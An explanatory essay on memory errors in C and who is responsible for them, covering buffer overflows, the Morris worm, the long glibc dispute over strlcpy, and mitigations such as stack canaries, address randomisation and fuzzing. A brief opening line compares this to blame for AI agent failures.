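# From blaming programmers to fixing tools: memory safety and responsibility for AI agent failures

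## What is a memory error, and who can be held responsible for one?

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The best-known kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data beyond the space reserved for it. Attackers have used memory errors since at least the Morris worm of 1988 to crash computers, read secrets and take control of machines. The errors are still common. For the makers of major operating systems and browsers, they account for 65 to 70 percent or more of recently reported vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), according to *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (van Oorschot, 2023).

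Programmers, companies and governments have disagreed for decades about who is responsible for memory errors. Some see a memory error as a mistake that a competent programmer avoids. Others see it as a defect in the programming language or the product, which the makers should remove. Large parts of the industry and several governments have moved from the first view towards the second. A similar dispute now surrounds AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. When an agent deletes the wrong files, people argue over whether the user was careless or the product was faulty.

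### A name that does not fit

Suppose a program written in C greets a user by name. C dates from the early 1970s and still underlies most operating systems.

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[8];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The second line reserves an eight-byte buffer called `name`. The third line uses `strcpy`, a function from C's standard library, to copy the user's input into the buffer one byte at a time. The function stops only after copying a zero byte, which marks the end of a piece of text in C. The fourth line prints the greeting.

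"Ann" fits because it takes up four bytes, three for the letters and one for the end marker. "Maximilian" takes up eleven. `strcpy` is given only the addresses to copy from and to, not where the destination ends, so it writes all eleven bytes, and the last three go into whatever lies next to the buffer.

What lies there is important. When one function calls another, the machine has to record the place in the program to which it will come back. This record is the return address, and the machine usually keeps it on the stack, the same region of memory that holds the function's own buffers. On a simple 32-bit machine, without the defences that later compilers added, the layout might look like this:

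| Bytes | Contents | After "Ann" | After "Maximilian" | After a 16-letter input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `name` | "Ann", end marker, four spare bytes | "Maximili" | letters 1–8 |
| 8–11 | bookkeeping for the calling function | unchanged | "an", end marker, one old byte | letters 9–12 |
| 12–15 | return address | unchanged | unchanged | letters 13–16 |

Maximilian may well see a correct greeting, since the printing function also keeps reading until it reaches an end marker. The damage causes trouble later, when the calling function relies on its corrupted bookkeeping data. Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe code, says in its explainer *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* that such crashes often happen far from the bug, which makes them hard to trace.

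The sixteen-letter input is worse because its last four letters replace the return address. When `greet` finishes, the processor jumps to whatever location those four bytes denote. Random letters will probably crash the program, but an attacker can choose letters that point to instructions they want to run, and can include those instructions in a longer input. The processor can run instructions carried in the input because computers don't strictly separate code from data in memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names this as one of the two root causes of the problem, along with the wide use of C and its descendant C++.

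An overflow can also do harm without overwriting a return address, for instance by changing a stored value that records whether the user is an administrator. Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too. In the Heartbleed incident of 2014, a missing bounds check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let outsiders read servers' memory.

### Errors of place and errors of time

All of these are spatial errors, in which the program accesses memory outside the object it is using. The other main kind is the temporal error.

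Suppose the program requests a piece of memory for each customer who logs in and gives it back when the customer leaves. Ann leaves, but one part of the program keeps the address of her record. When Boris logs in, the system reuses that memory for his record. The next time the program uses the old address, it reads Boris's data as if it were Ann's, or writes Ann's changes into his record. This error is called a use-after-free. Checking lengths would not catch it, because every access falls inside a record of the right size. A related error, the double free, gives the same memory back twice and can corrupt the system's list of available memory.

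Researchers classify the remaining errors differently. Van Oorschot puts reading a variable before the program has stored anything in it in a third category. *Comprehensive Memory Safety Validation* (Huang, Payer and colleagues, 2024) counts that as a temporal error and uses the third category for type errors, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, such as a number as an address. However, the security engineer Alex Gaynor wrote in *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* (2019) that out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and use-after-frees make up the majority of memory-safety vulnerabilities.

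### The same input with a check

In Java or Rust, an array comes with a record of its length. Before the program writes to a position, it compares that position with the length. An eight-byte buffer has positions 0 to 7. The ninth byte of "Maximilian" would go to position 8, so the comparison fails and the program does not write the byte. In Rust, as van Oorschot explains in a second 2023 article, requesting a position that does not exist stops the program, unless the programmer has used a more cautious form of request, which returns a value meaning "nothing there".

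The program still has a bug. Maximilian gets no greeting, and anyone who can stop a server can do some damage. But the return address is intact and nobody else's data has leaked. The check also takes extra computation. In *Software Memory Safety* (2023), the US National Security Agency warned of considerable overhead from checking every array access that could go out of bounds. Java reduces this overhead by leaving out checks where the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, can prove that an access is safe.

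Bounds checks catch only errors of place. To prevent errors of time, most memory-safe languages use garbage collection, in which the runtime system finds and reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach. Rust prevents the same errors with ownership rules that its compiler enforces before the program runs.

A memory-safe language has rules or run-time checks that prevent memory errors unless the programmer opts out. Rust, Go, C#, Java, Swift, Python and JavaScript are memory-safe, while C, C++ and assembly language are not. According to Gaynor, programmers have to do extra work to prevent these errors in an unsafe language but have to go out of their way to cause them in a safe one. Rust programmers opt out by labelling a block of code "unsafe", and the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety inside that block.

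Memory safety comes in degrees. The first of van Oorschot's four levels rules out spatial and temporal errors, and the higher ones deal with uninitialised variables, memory that a program never releases, and conflicts between tasks that use the same memory at once. Memory safety does not stop a web forum from running malicious code that a visitor typed into a comment, or a user from installing a harmful program. Safe languages also often depend on supporting software written in C or C++, where memory errors can still occur.

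### Six candidates for one bug

Suppose a company sells the greeting program, and a stranger takes control of a customer's machine by sending the program a carefully chosen name. At least six parties had a part in this.

The programmer called `strcpy` without checking the length of the input. C leaves that check to programmers, and the documentation warns them about it, so the omission looks careless. But the obvious fixes can also fail. The function `strncpy` accepts a maximum number of bytes, but if the programmer sets it to eight, "Maximilian" fills the buffer and leaves no room for an end marker, so the next line of the program reads on into neighbouring memory. Rejecting names longer than eight letters still lets through "Benjamin", which needs nine bytes including the end marker.

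The library function's author supplied a copying routine that cannot detect an overflow. More careful code inside the function would not have helped, because C does not pass it the information it would need. The author could only have offered a different function and withdrawn the old one, but libraries tend to keep such functions so that existing programs keep working.

That leads back to the designers of the language and the committee that maintains its standard. They left out bounds checks in favour of speed and direct access to memory, which software that controls hardware needs. The standard classes an out-of-bounds access as "undefined behavior", so a compiler may do anything with it and still comply. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and for All* (2024), DARPA, the US defence research agency, named both direct manipulation of memory and undefined behaviour as ways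 in which memory errors arise.

The company chose the language, set the deadline and the testing budget, and was paid for the product. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has asked in what other industry the market would tolerate such well-understood dangers for decades. Part of the explanation is a market failure that 21 researchers and practitioners describe in *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*. Vendors bear few of the costs of memory errors, and customers do not ask for safer products because they cannot recognise them. A vendor can also truthfully say that its methods match the industry's best practice.

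The customer who operated the machine may have gone months without installing an available fix. A bank with a security department has less excuse for this than a village school, though both may have to keep up with frequent fixes from dozens of suppliers.

The last of the six is the attacker, the only one who meant any harm. According to course notes from Rutgers University, a memory bug becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can trigger it deliberately and influence what the program reads or writes. Most people would place the heaviest moral blame on the attacker. But convicting the attacker doesn't change the eight-byte buffer, so someone else can exploit it by sending the same name.

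### Fault and prevention

Arguments about blame often merge the question of who was at fault for a particular bug with the question of who is best placed to prevent many more like it.

Fault concerns past conduct, and several parties can share it. An attacker, a careless programmer and a company that skipped its tests can all be at fault for the same harm, and one party's guilt does not excuse the others. Responsibility for prevention depends on who has the power and knowledge to prevent future errors, and at what cost. A blameless party can still be the one able to prevent many future bugs at the lowest cost. Under strict liability, the law has long held people responsible for certain harms even when they did nothing wrong.

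Suppose careful programmers get 999 out of every 1,000 buffer copies right. A product with 10,000 copies would then contain about ten overflows, and it may be fair to blame the programmer responsible for each one. Even if blame halves the error rate, five overflows remain, and an attacker may need only one, since a single faulty line among millions can be enough to give total control of a system. Automatic bounds checks would stop all ten from overwriting anything. CISA and partner agencies reached a similar judgement about training in a December 2023 guide. Training can reduce the number of errors, but even the most experienced developers make them, so the agencies recommend it only as a bridge to stronger technical controls.

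Fault can still matter, and prevention does not always fall to whoever makes the tools. The prospect of blame can make people and companies careful, and a party that could prevent harm may have no reason to do so until someone holds it to account. Who can prevent the harm also depends on the bug. Whoever chooses the language for a new program has great power to prevent memory errors, but that choice comes too late for the billions of lines of C and C++ already in use, which the 21 authors think are probably impossible to replace entirely. When a fix exists but has not been installed on a machine, the machine's operator may be the only person who can help.

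A responsibility norm is a shared expectation about who must prevent a kind of failure and who answers for it. "Programmers should check their lengths" is one such norm, and "companies should not sell products in which a missed check lets an attacker take over the machine" is another. The party expected to prevent a failure need not be the one that answers for it, and policy documents can blur the two. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed placing responsibility on those most able to prevent bad outcomes, but legal liability on companies at fault for failing to take reasonable precautions. Norms can also lose official support. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the strategy that replaced it in March 2026 departs from the aim of shifting liability towards software developers.

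Under the newer norm, makers should build products that are secure by design and secure by default. A product is secure by design if it is built so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur or cannot do harm. In October 2023, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies used the term more loosely, for products that reasonably protect against intruders, and conceded that such products would still have vulnerabilities. A product is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, without extra steps by the user. The agencies add that it should cost no more, and compare the protections to the seatbelts in every new car. They treat security by default as a form of security by design, but the two can require different work. Rewriting the greeting program in a memory-safe language would change its design so that no name, however long, could overwrite the return address. Shipping the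 old C program with its network connection switched off would be a safer default, but the overflow would remain, and customers who turned the connection on would be exposed to it.

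## Who was blamed for buffer overflows, and on what argument?

The idea that the makers of a language should prevent memory errors is older than C. In 1961 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare began designing a version of the language ALGOL 60 for a small computer-manufacturing division of Elliott Brothers. His first principle was that no program, however faulty, should be able to make the machine "run wild", so his version checked that every array access was within bounds. These checks used memory, which was so scarce that a program one word too long could not run.

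Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off in finished programs to make them run faster. Hoare recalled in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980), that they unanimously refused, because they knew how often such errors occurred in everyday use and how disastrous an undetected one could be. He noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned this lesson. In any respectable branch of engineering, he added, such neglect would long have been against the law.

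This is one firm's experience, told from memory, and the same customers did not always choose protection. They had asked to drop ALGOL's rule that programmers must declare every variable, and Hoare passed the request to the language's working group in 1963. The group refused because declarations expose mistakes that are hard to find in a running program. Hoare came to believe that a designer should prevent as many programming errors as possible, or ensure that the compiler reliably catches them.

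### "Trust the programmer"

The committee that first standardised C in the 1980s wanted to preserve the "spirit of C", which it summed up in a few proverbs. The first was "Trust the programmer" and the second was "Don't prevent the programmer from doing what needs to be done". David Keaton, a later head of the C committee, repeated them in *Programming Language C* (2020), a charter for a revision of the standard. Another proverb was that speed mattered more than portability. The committee also did not want to make most programmers change their existing programs.

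Trust in the proverb means both permission and reliance. Someone who writes software to control a device needs permission to use memory addresses that a stricter language would forbid. Leaving every length check to the programmer means relying on the programmer to get them all right. The proverb doesn't assign blame, but when an overflow occurs in a language without checks, the programmer is the obvious person to ask about it.

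### The worm and `gets`

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It reached fewer than 5 percent of them, but it infected many of those repeatedly until they could do no other work. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the program, described it later that month in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988). A second report followed, *The Internet Worm Incident*.

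The worm got into some machines through `fingerd`, a service that gave out information about a machine's users. `fingerd` read each request with `gets`, a C library function that copies a line of input into a buffer. The buffer held 512 bytes and the worm sent 536. The excess overwrote part of the stack, including the return address, which now pointed back into the buffer, where the worm had placed instructions that opened a command line for it. This worked on VAX computers. On Sun machines it only crashed the service, because the worm's author had not included suitable instructions, though Spafford thought writing them would have taken only hours. Bounds checks would not have stopped the worm's other methods, which were guessing passwords, exploiting logins that machines accepted without a password, and using a debugging option that many administrators left switched on in their mail software.

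`gets` is more dangerous than `strcpy`. A programmer can check a string's length before copying it with `strcpy`. But `gets` reads the input itself, so the programmer cannot check its length beforehand, and the call does not include the size of the buffer. There is therefore no safe way to use `gets` on input that a stranger can send.

Spafford observed that experienced C programmers knew about the problems with `gets` and several similar functions but kept using them. He thought it worse that the coming American standard for C would make these functions an official part of the language. He proposed developing replacements that accept a buffer size, then searching every server and privileged program for unchecked uses of the old functions. The Berkeley group, which maintained the affected version of Unix, had already searched its servers for `gets` and found it in only two. In the second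 report, Spafford was less hopeful. He expected programmers to keep using the functions and thought they might introduce new flaws as memory of the worm faded.

The public argument about blame focused on the worm's author, the vendors, and the operators of the infected machines. The *New York Times* had identified the author as Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell. Some people wanted Morris in prison. Others said he deserved a reward, and that the vendors and operators should be punished for sloppy security. Spafford rejected the charge against operators because many had no source code, no money for new versions, or nobody who could modify the system. He compared blaming them to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. That comparison is a weaker defense of the vendors, who had built the systems. Spafford's account of the argument does not mention the people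 who wrote `fingerd` or designed `gets`. Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year.

### A safer copy, refused

The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused version of Unix, wrote the kind of replacement Spafford had asked for. Their `strlcpy` takes the size of the destination as well as the two addresses. Given "Maximilian" and the eight-byte buffer, it writes "Maximil" and an end marker, and returns 10, the length of the full name. The program can tell that the name was cut short because 10 letters don't fit in the buffer. If the programmer ignores the returned number, the greeting is wrong, but the return address is not overwritten. A companion function, `strlcat`, adds one string to the end of another in the same way.

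On 8 August 2000 the programmer Christoph Hellwig (2000) offered both functions to the GNU C Library, or glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems. His covering message mistakenly described the returned number as the number of characters copied, but the attached code returned the length of the source string. A programmer who believed the message and compared the result with the length of the source string would always find them equal, and would conclude that the whole string had been copied even when it had not.

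Ulrich Drepper, who then maintained the library, refused the same day. Drepper (2000) called the functions "horribly inefficient BSD crap" and wrote, "Correct string handling means that you always know how long your strings are". A programmer who knows the length can use `memcpy`, which copies a stated number of bytes. Drepper added that people who used `strcat`, the older function for joining strings, "deserved to be punished".

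When Hellwig protested that some people preferred clean and safe solutions to fast ones, Drepper gave a better reason for opposing `strlcpy`. If a string is too long, the program should find more memory or report an error, and a function that silently stops copying hides the bug. Suppose a program has an 18-byte buffer for the name of a folder it is about to delete, and receives `/home/ann/letters-old`. `strlcpy` keeps the first 17 characters, so the program deletes `/home/ann/letters` instead. This is an objection to the tool's design, and it would hold even if all programmers were careless. Chiaki Ishikawa (2000) accepted Drepper's argument for new programs, but noted that someone running a server may discover an overflow in an essential program, and `strlcpy` could keep that program running while somebody repaired the cause.

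The glibc developers refused to add `strlcpy` and `strlcat` for more than two decades. When a user filed a formal request, *Please add strlcpy and strlcat (attached)* (2004), the glibc developer Roland McGrath replied the next day, "We don't consider them worthwhile". In 2012 Paul Eggert, a computer scientist at UCLA who worked on the library, added that the size argument was one more thing for programmers to get wrong. His own example passed the size as the second argument, but `strlcpy` takes it as the third. The working group for POSIX, a common standard for Unix-like systems, had also left the functions out. One of its members, who signed as msbrown (2012), wrote in a comment on *The ups and downs of strlcpy()* that glibc developers had argued in the group that using the functions correctly usually took more lines of code than writing the operation from scratch.

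OpenBSD's developers were thinking of existing code. A slide from a 2013 talk, *Compare to strlcpy / strlcat*, gives ease of auditing and repair as the functions' main purpose. Programmers writing new critical code could use other techniques, but without a simple replacement nobody would fix much of the old code.

### The argument of 2014

The dispute resumed in August 2014. David Wheeler, who had written a guide to secure programming, asked in *Implement C11 annex K?* (2014) whether glibc would accept a different family of checked functions, which the 2011 C standard included as an option. Rich Felker, who wrote another C library, objected that when one of these functions detects an error, it calls a handler that the whole program shares, and the standard leaves open what the default handler does. The handler may therefore shut down the entire program when the component that called the function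 expected to receive an error code and carry on.

Felker disliked `strlcpy` too and never recommended it, but wanted glibc to include it. Many programs included their own version for systems that lacked one, and at least 75 percent of the home-made versions Felker had seen contained critical bugs. That figure is one expert's impression, but it suggests that leaving the function out of glibc did harm that Drepper had not mentioned, because people used it anyway. Felker also thought that `strlcpy` would help programmers check for dangerous errors if they were stuck in the habit of copying and joining strings.

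Wheeler made the broader case for `strlcpy` in *Time to add strlcpy/strlcat FINALLY* (2014). Misusing `strlcpy` will probably lose some text, while misusing `strcpy` can give an attacker control of the machine. Many environments forbid buffers that grow as needed, so advice to use them did not help there.

Eggert was the main opponent. Long before, he had examined the first few uses of `strlcpy` in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and found that the function had fixed no bugs there and may have introduced one by cutting a string short. He admitted that the study was brief but bet that it contained more evidence than Wheeler's list of experts. The sample was also small and came from a program written by security specialists, who probably have the fewest overflows to fix. Eggert also objected that `strlcpy` has to read the source string to its end to report the full length,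 so an attacker could waste a machine's time with an enormous string. Felker replied that `snprintf`, which glibc already had, shared this weakness.

A month later Florian Weimer of Red Hat submitted a patch for `strlcpy`. Eggert called the interface poorly designed and the manual's praise of it "propaganda". Weimer (2014) replied that the manual already described the older `strncpy` as rarely useful. Eggert thought `strlcpy` was rarely useful too. Weimer tried again in November 2015, and Eggert still did not agree.

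Eggert changed his mind because the POSIX group had reversed itself and planned to include the functions in its next edition. In April 2023 Weimer (2023) posted new patches and asked whether Eggert still objected. Eggert (2023) withdrew his objection, on conditions. He still considered the functions "misguided", but he thought compatibility with POSIX was more important, so long as the harm fell only on people who "insist on using the API despite being warned". He asked for clear warnings in the manual. He also wanted OpenBSD's simple code, because Weimer's version had undefined behaviour in rare cases where OpenBSD's did not. The functions were added in glibc 2.38, nearly 23 years after Hellwig's proposal.

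This was hardly a change of position. Weimer's patch kept Drepper's point about truncation by leaving in place the manual's warning that functions which cut strings short are generally poor choices for text. The patch also shows that glibc still included a checked variant of `gets` 34 years after the worm. The condition about harm is hard to meet, because if a programmer ignores the warning, the people who lose files or passwords will mostly be the program's users, who have never seen the manual.

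### The committee qualifies its trust

The C committee changed its position sooner than the library did, though the change was small. It endorsed its original principles again in 1994. At a meeting in London in June 2007, members said that the goal of trusting the programmer was "outdated in respect to the security and safety programming communities". They did not want to abandon it altogether, but thought the next standard should recognise that programmers need to be able to check their work. They also added "Make support for safety and security demonstrable" to the list of principles. "Trust the programmer" still headed the list in Keaton's charter of 2020.

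The phrase no longer appears in a newer charter, *The C Standard charter* (N3280), by Seacord, Łukasiewicz and colleagues. The old proverb combined permission for programmers with reliance on them, and two of the charter's 16 principles separate these, keeping the permission while reducing the reliance somewhat. "Allow programming freedom" lets programmers bypass safety checks when they must, though the language should minimise the need. "Enable secure programming" includes memory safety among the properties people need to reason about a program's security. *The C Standard charter* also proposes eliminating or reducing undefined behaviour, which would shift some of the work to the language. But it repeats the 2007 remark about programmers' ability to check their work, so much of the checking would remain the programmer's job.

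### The argument from skill

Drepper's view of string handling relies on an argument that many programmers have found convincing. Set out in full, it has three premises:

1. Programmers know that they must not copy more than the destination can hold.
2. A competent programmer can follow this rule.
3. Anyone who breaks a known rule that they could have followed is at fault.

So an overflow is the personal fault of whoever wrote the code.

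Experienced programmers can know the rule, as Spafford's remark suggests they do, and still be wrong about the length. In the August 2014 thread, for example, Russ Allbery posted a function that joins a list of strings by adding up their lengths, reserving that much memory and copying the strings in. Allbery used the checked copying functions `strlcpy` and `strlcat` in case the sum was wrong. Within an hour the glibc developer Joseph Myers pointed out that the sum could exceed the largest number the variable can hold. It would then wrap round to a small number, and the program would reserve too little memory. Allbery's version would have cut the text short, while a version with unchecked copying would have overflowed. Less than five hours later, Felker wrote that the checked functions were unnecessary here because "the length is known to be correct".

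Allbery replied that people who argued this way were confident in their own ability, and that he was less confident in his. He then wrote out several versions of the loop. In the version with unchecked copying, he typed the digit 1 where the code needed the letter *i*, so it would have copied the second string over and over. If that string was longer than the ones after it, the program would have written past the end of the buffer. Wheeler, who wrote the secure programming guide, had earlier claimed that `snprintf` can leave out the end marker when the text is too long, and Felker had corrected him. None of these slips did any damage, and colleagues caught two of them, which is a point in favour of code review. But experts made these slips while writing about string handling for readers who were looking for mistakes.

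The claim that a competent programmer can follow the rule is therefore ambiguous. It is plainly true of any single copy. The argument needs it to be true of all of them together. Suppose that a large product contains a million risky operations and that its programmers get one in 10,000 wrong. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the figures are:

- expected errors: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100
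- chance of no errors at all: (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44

If the programmers become ten times as careful, ten errors remain on average, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of an error-free product, they would have to make no more than one mistake in 1.44 million operations, an error rate 144 times lower than the one they started with.

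The same numbers may explain why the argument has seemed so plausible. Suppose 200 equally careful programmers share the work, with 5,000 operations each. Each makes half a mistake on average and has about a 61 percent chance of making none, so roughly 121 of the 200 will have a perfect record. Their experience suggests that a competent person can follow the rule, and the other 79 look careless, although the two groups differ only in luck.

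Real mistakes are not independent. Some programmers are better than others, difficult code has more errors than easy code, and testing and review remove many errors. If review caught 90 of the 100 errors, ten would remain, and not all of those would be useful to an attacker.

Each remaining error may still be the fault of the programmer who made it. The case for blaming the programmer is strongest with `gets`, because avoiding that function takes one decision, while checking buffer lengths takes thousands. But a library's maintainers can also make that decision once for everyone by removing the function.

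More effort by programmers does not always solve the problem. In his lecture, Hoare describes a large software project at Elliott that was running late. He told the programmers that they were personally responsible for delivering a new compiler by the date they had promised. They worked night and day and met the date. But the compiler processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the existing one, because it kept moving data between main memory and a much slower store. Hoare's team doubled its speed twice, but the project had to be abandoned. Hoare held himself responsible, as the project's designer and manager.

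Drepper was right that a program has to know how long its strings are, and Hoare would have agreed. His early ALGOL compiler stored the bounds of every array and checked them whenever the program used the array. A C programmer who follows Drepper's advice has to track the same numbers by hand and keep them correct through every later change to the code.

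## Why did companies train programmers and block attacks before changing languages?

In 1996 Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published a guide to taking over programs by overflowing a buffer on the stack. Programmers had known about such attacks for years, but few people carried them out. The security researcher Crispin Cowan recalled in a later talk, *StackGuard*, that the attacks became rampant after the guide appeared. By then companies depended on huge amounts of C and C++ that they could not quickly rewrite. For the next two decades they mostly kept both languages, while training programmers to make fewer mistakes and adding mitigations, which are defences that leave a bug in place but make it harder to exploit.

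The people who built the mitigations knew that the language was at the root of the problem. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) traced every vulnerability it described to C's lack of type safety, which lets input for one variable change another. But moving to a safer language meant rewriting a program, while the paper's defence only required recompiling it.

### A canary beside the return address

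StackGuard added fewer than 100 lines to a C compiler. The altered compiler places an extra value, the canary, next to each return address. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. In the greeting program, the stack would now look like this:

| Bytes | Contents | After a 20-letter input |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `name` | letters 1–8 |
| 8–11 | bookkeeping for the calling function | letters 9–12 |
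| 12–15 | canary | letters 13–16 |
| 16–19 | return address | letters 17–20 |

`greet` writes the canary when it starts and compares it with a copy stored elsewhere before it returns. An overflow writes its bytes in order, so it cannot reach the return address without changing the canary first. The comparison then fails, and the program stops without using the return address. The program chooses its canaries at random each time it starts, so an attacker cannot simply include the right value in the input.

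"Maximilian" would get past this check, because its last bytes damage the bookkeeping but don't reach the canary. Microsoft has offered its own version of the check since Windows XP. According to Microsoft's *Software Defense* (2013), it puts the canary directly after the function's variables, where it would catch this overflow too.

Cowan and colleagues tried eight known attacks, all of which gave the attacker a command line when StackGuard was not used. All eight failed when StackGuard's canaries were added, including two that became public only after StackGuard existed. But two of the others failed only by chance, because the canaries had shifted nearby data, and adjusted versions succeeded. One replaced the address of a function the program would call later, and the other changed data outside the stack.

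The checks made a C compiler about 7 percent slower. They slowed a small indexing program by 42 to 80 percent, depending on how much text it indexed. The researchers thought this acceptable because only programs with special privileges needed the protection. They acknowledged that checking the bounds of every access would have stopped all overflows, but the tool that did this for C slowed some programs much more.

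With canaries, a failed attack crashed the program instead of giving the attacker control of it. A company could therefore wait until its next regular release to fix the overflow, which also made the overflow easier to tolerate.

The check runs only when a function ends, so attackers looked for ways to act before it. On Windows, the stack also held the addresses of exception handlers, code that runs when something goes wrong. An attacker could overwrite one of these addresses and then cause an error, and the program would jump to the attacker's code without reaching the check. Microsoft responded with a list of permitted handlers, but attackers could get around it if a single browser plug-in had been compiled without the list. A later defence checked the whole chain of handlers and did not require recompiling. Windows Vista included it in 2008 but left it off by default. Windows 8 turned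 it on, but only for programs built for that version or later.

### Data that cannot run, and addresses that move

Another approach was to stop the processor from running instructions carried in the input. In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a Linux patch that made the stack non-executable. An attacker could still replace the return address, but if it pointed to code on the stack, the program would crash. Programs ran as fast as before and did not need to be recompiled, but the patch required a modified operating system and had to make exceptions for legitimate programs that ran code from the stack.

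Other developers extended the idea to the rest of memory. *Memory Errors*, a history by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, traces this work from the Linux project PaX in 2000 to OpenBSD's 2003 rule that no memory may be both writable and executable. Microsoft added a version to Windows XP in 2004.

Peslyak himself had described a way around the patch within months. The attacker doesn't need to supply any code, because the standard library already contains a function that runs commands, and the attacker can point the return address there. Attackers later learned to chain together short fragments of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming.

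To use existing code, an attacker has to know where it is. Address randomisation, which PaX introduced in 2001, places parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts. If the system chooses among 65,536 positions for the library, a single guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. Randomisation adds little running time, but a program's own code can move only if it was compiled to work at any address.

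One leaked address can undo this protection. Functions within a library stay the same distance apart wherever the library is loaded. If a bug reveals one function's address, and the attacker knows that the function they want lies 40,000 bytes after it, they only have to add 40,000. Errors that let an outsider read memory therefore became useful to attackers even when they revealed no passwords. The first of many published attacks on PaX's randomisation appeared the same year, and van der Veen and colleagues note that a local attacker could read the addresses from a file that Linux provided.

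Together, the defences made attacks much harder. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) described a change from easily exploited stack overflows to difficult chains of several exploits. Matt Miller worked on these defences at Microsoft and had proposed the check on exception handlers.

### Microsoft stops to train

Microsoft at first relied on a few specialists to secure Windows. Lipner (2010), who helped run the company's security work, recalled that Microsoft assigned three program managers to review the system and later added training and "bug bashes". Michael Howard, one of the specialists, wrote in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that helping teams individually did not scale. Teams kept asking the same questions about code, so he and David LeBlanc answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

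In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda hit Microsoft's products, and some customers reconsidered using its web server. That autumn the team building .NET, a new platform for writing software, found security bugs in its own work. The team paused development, trained everyone and searched for more bugs.

Bill Gates extended this effort to the whole company in a memo of 15 January 2002, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When features and security conflicted, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". He added that Microsoft was training all its developers in secure coding. About 7,000 of them were to stop development that February for training, according to a *New York Times* report cited in a talk on the website of USENIX, a computing association.

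Gates also hoped that software would eventually be so secure that customers never had to worry about it, and thought only the redesign around .NET made this possible. Microsoft already had a memory-safe language, C#, which was the main language of .NET. But C# relies on garbage collection, and Miller (2020) considered it unsuitable for much of the software that applications run on. Windows was still written largely in C and C++.

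The temporary halts grew into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Senior managers approved it around 2004, by Lipner's account in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) described how it added security work to each phase of development. Teams identified likely threats while designing a product, ran tools that scan source code for errors while writing it, and then reviewed and tested the code. Microsoft said the process had "significantly reduced" the number and severity of vulnerabilities, as Naraine (2005) reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. That was the company's judgement of its own programme, and it does not separate the effect of training from that of the tools.

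Much of the process asked programmers to know more and take more care. The list of banned functions went further by taking choices away. *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* (Howard, 2011) explained that C's standard library dated from a time when computers were less connected and faced different threats. A file called `banned.h` helped programmers find forbidden calls in their code. Microsoft (2009) said it would soon ban `memcpy`, the function Drepper had recommended to programmers who knew the lengths of their strings. Its replacement, `memcpy_s`, also takes the size of the destination.

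The ban seems to have removed many bugs. *Helping Embedded Developers Code More Securely* (Speers, 2019) cites a Microsoft presentation that credited the ban with 41 percent of the bugs removed early in the development of Windows Vista. The figure does not show how many of those bugs an attacker could have used. Programmers also still had to keep track of lengths, because `memcpy_s` is safe only if they give it the correct size.

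Canaries and non-executable memory required almost no work from programmers. A team could add canaries by recompiling with a different setting, and the protection worked equally well for programmers who had learned nothing from the training. But neither defense prevented programmers from writing overflows.

### Finding bugs by machine

Companies also searched for errors that programmers had already made. One method was fuzzing, which means running a program many times on random or unusual input and recording the crashes. A fuzzer that tried names of different lengths would soon overflow the buffer in `greet`. But a small overflow may not cause a crash, as with "Maximilian", and the fuzzer would then miss it.

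AddressSanitizer, a tool from Google, detects such errors while the program runs. During compilation, it adds instructions that surround each buffer with forbidden bytes and check a map of usable memory before each access. Copying "Maximilian" would touch a forbidden byte, so the program would stop and print a report that helps the programmer find the faulty line. The tool also delays the reuse of freed memory. If the program used Ann's old address after she logged out, it would probably reach memory still marked as forbidden instead of Boris's record.

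This checking takes time and memory, so developers use AddressSanitizer mainly for testing. An older tool, Purify, made programs two to five times slower, and Cowan and colleagues considered it suitable only for debugging.

Testing finds only the errors that some test input triggers. If an overflow occurs only when a file begins with four particular bytes, a random file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Better fuzzers improve these odds by keeping and varying any input that reaches new parts of the program, but they cannot show that no errors remain. Bug-finding tools also take up people's time. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) says that fuzzing produced "haystacks of crashes" to sort through, and that some code-scanning tools took a month or two to learn.

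### Fewer stack overflows, but still 70 percent

Van Oorschot notes that stack overflows had almost disappeared among Microsoft's vulnerabilities by 2019. Miller's chart of patched flaws shows 31 cases of stack corruption in 2006 and 11 in 2019, while the total number of flaws rose about fivefold. Canaries cannot fully explain the drop, since they leave the bug in place. Microsoft also credited its code-scanning tools, which handle the stack well because a buffer there usually lasts only as long as one function. Memory on the heap, which holds data that must last longer, is harder to follow because many parts of a program may keep its address.

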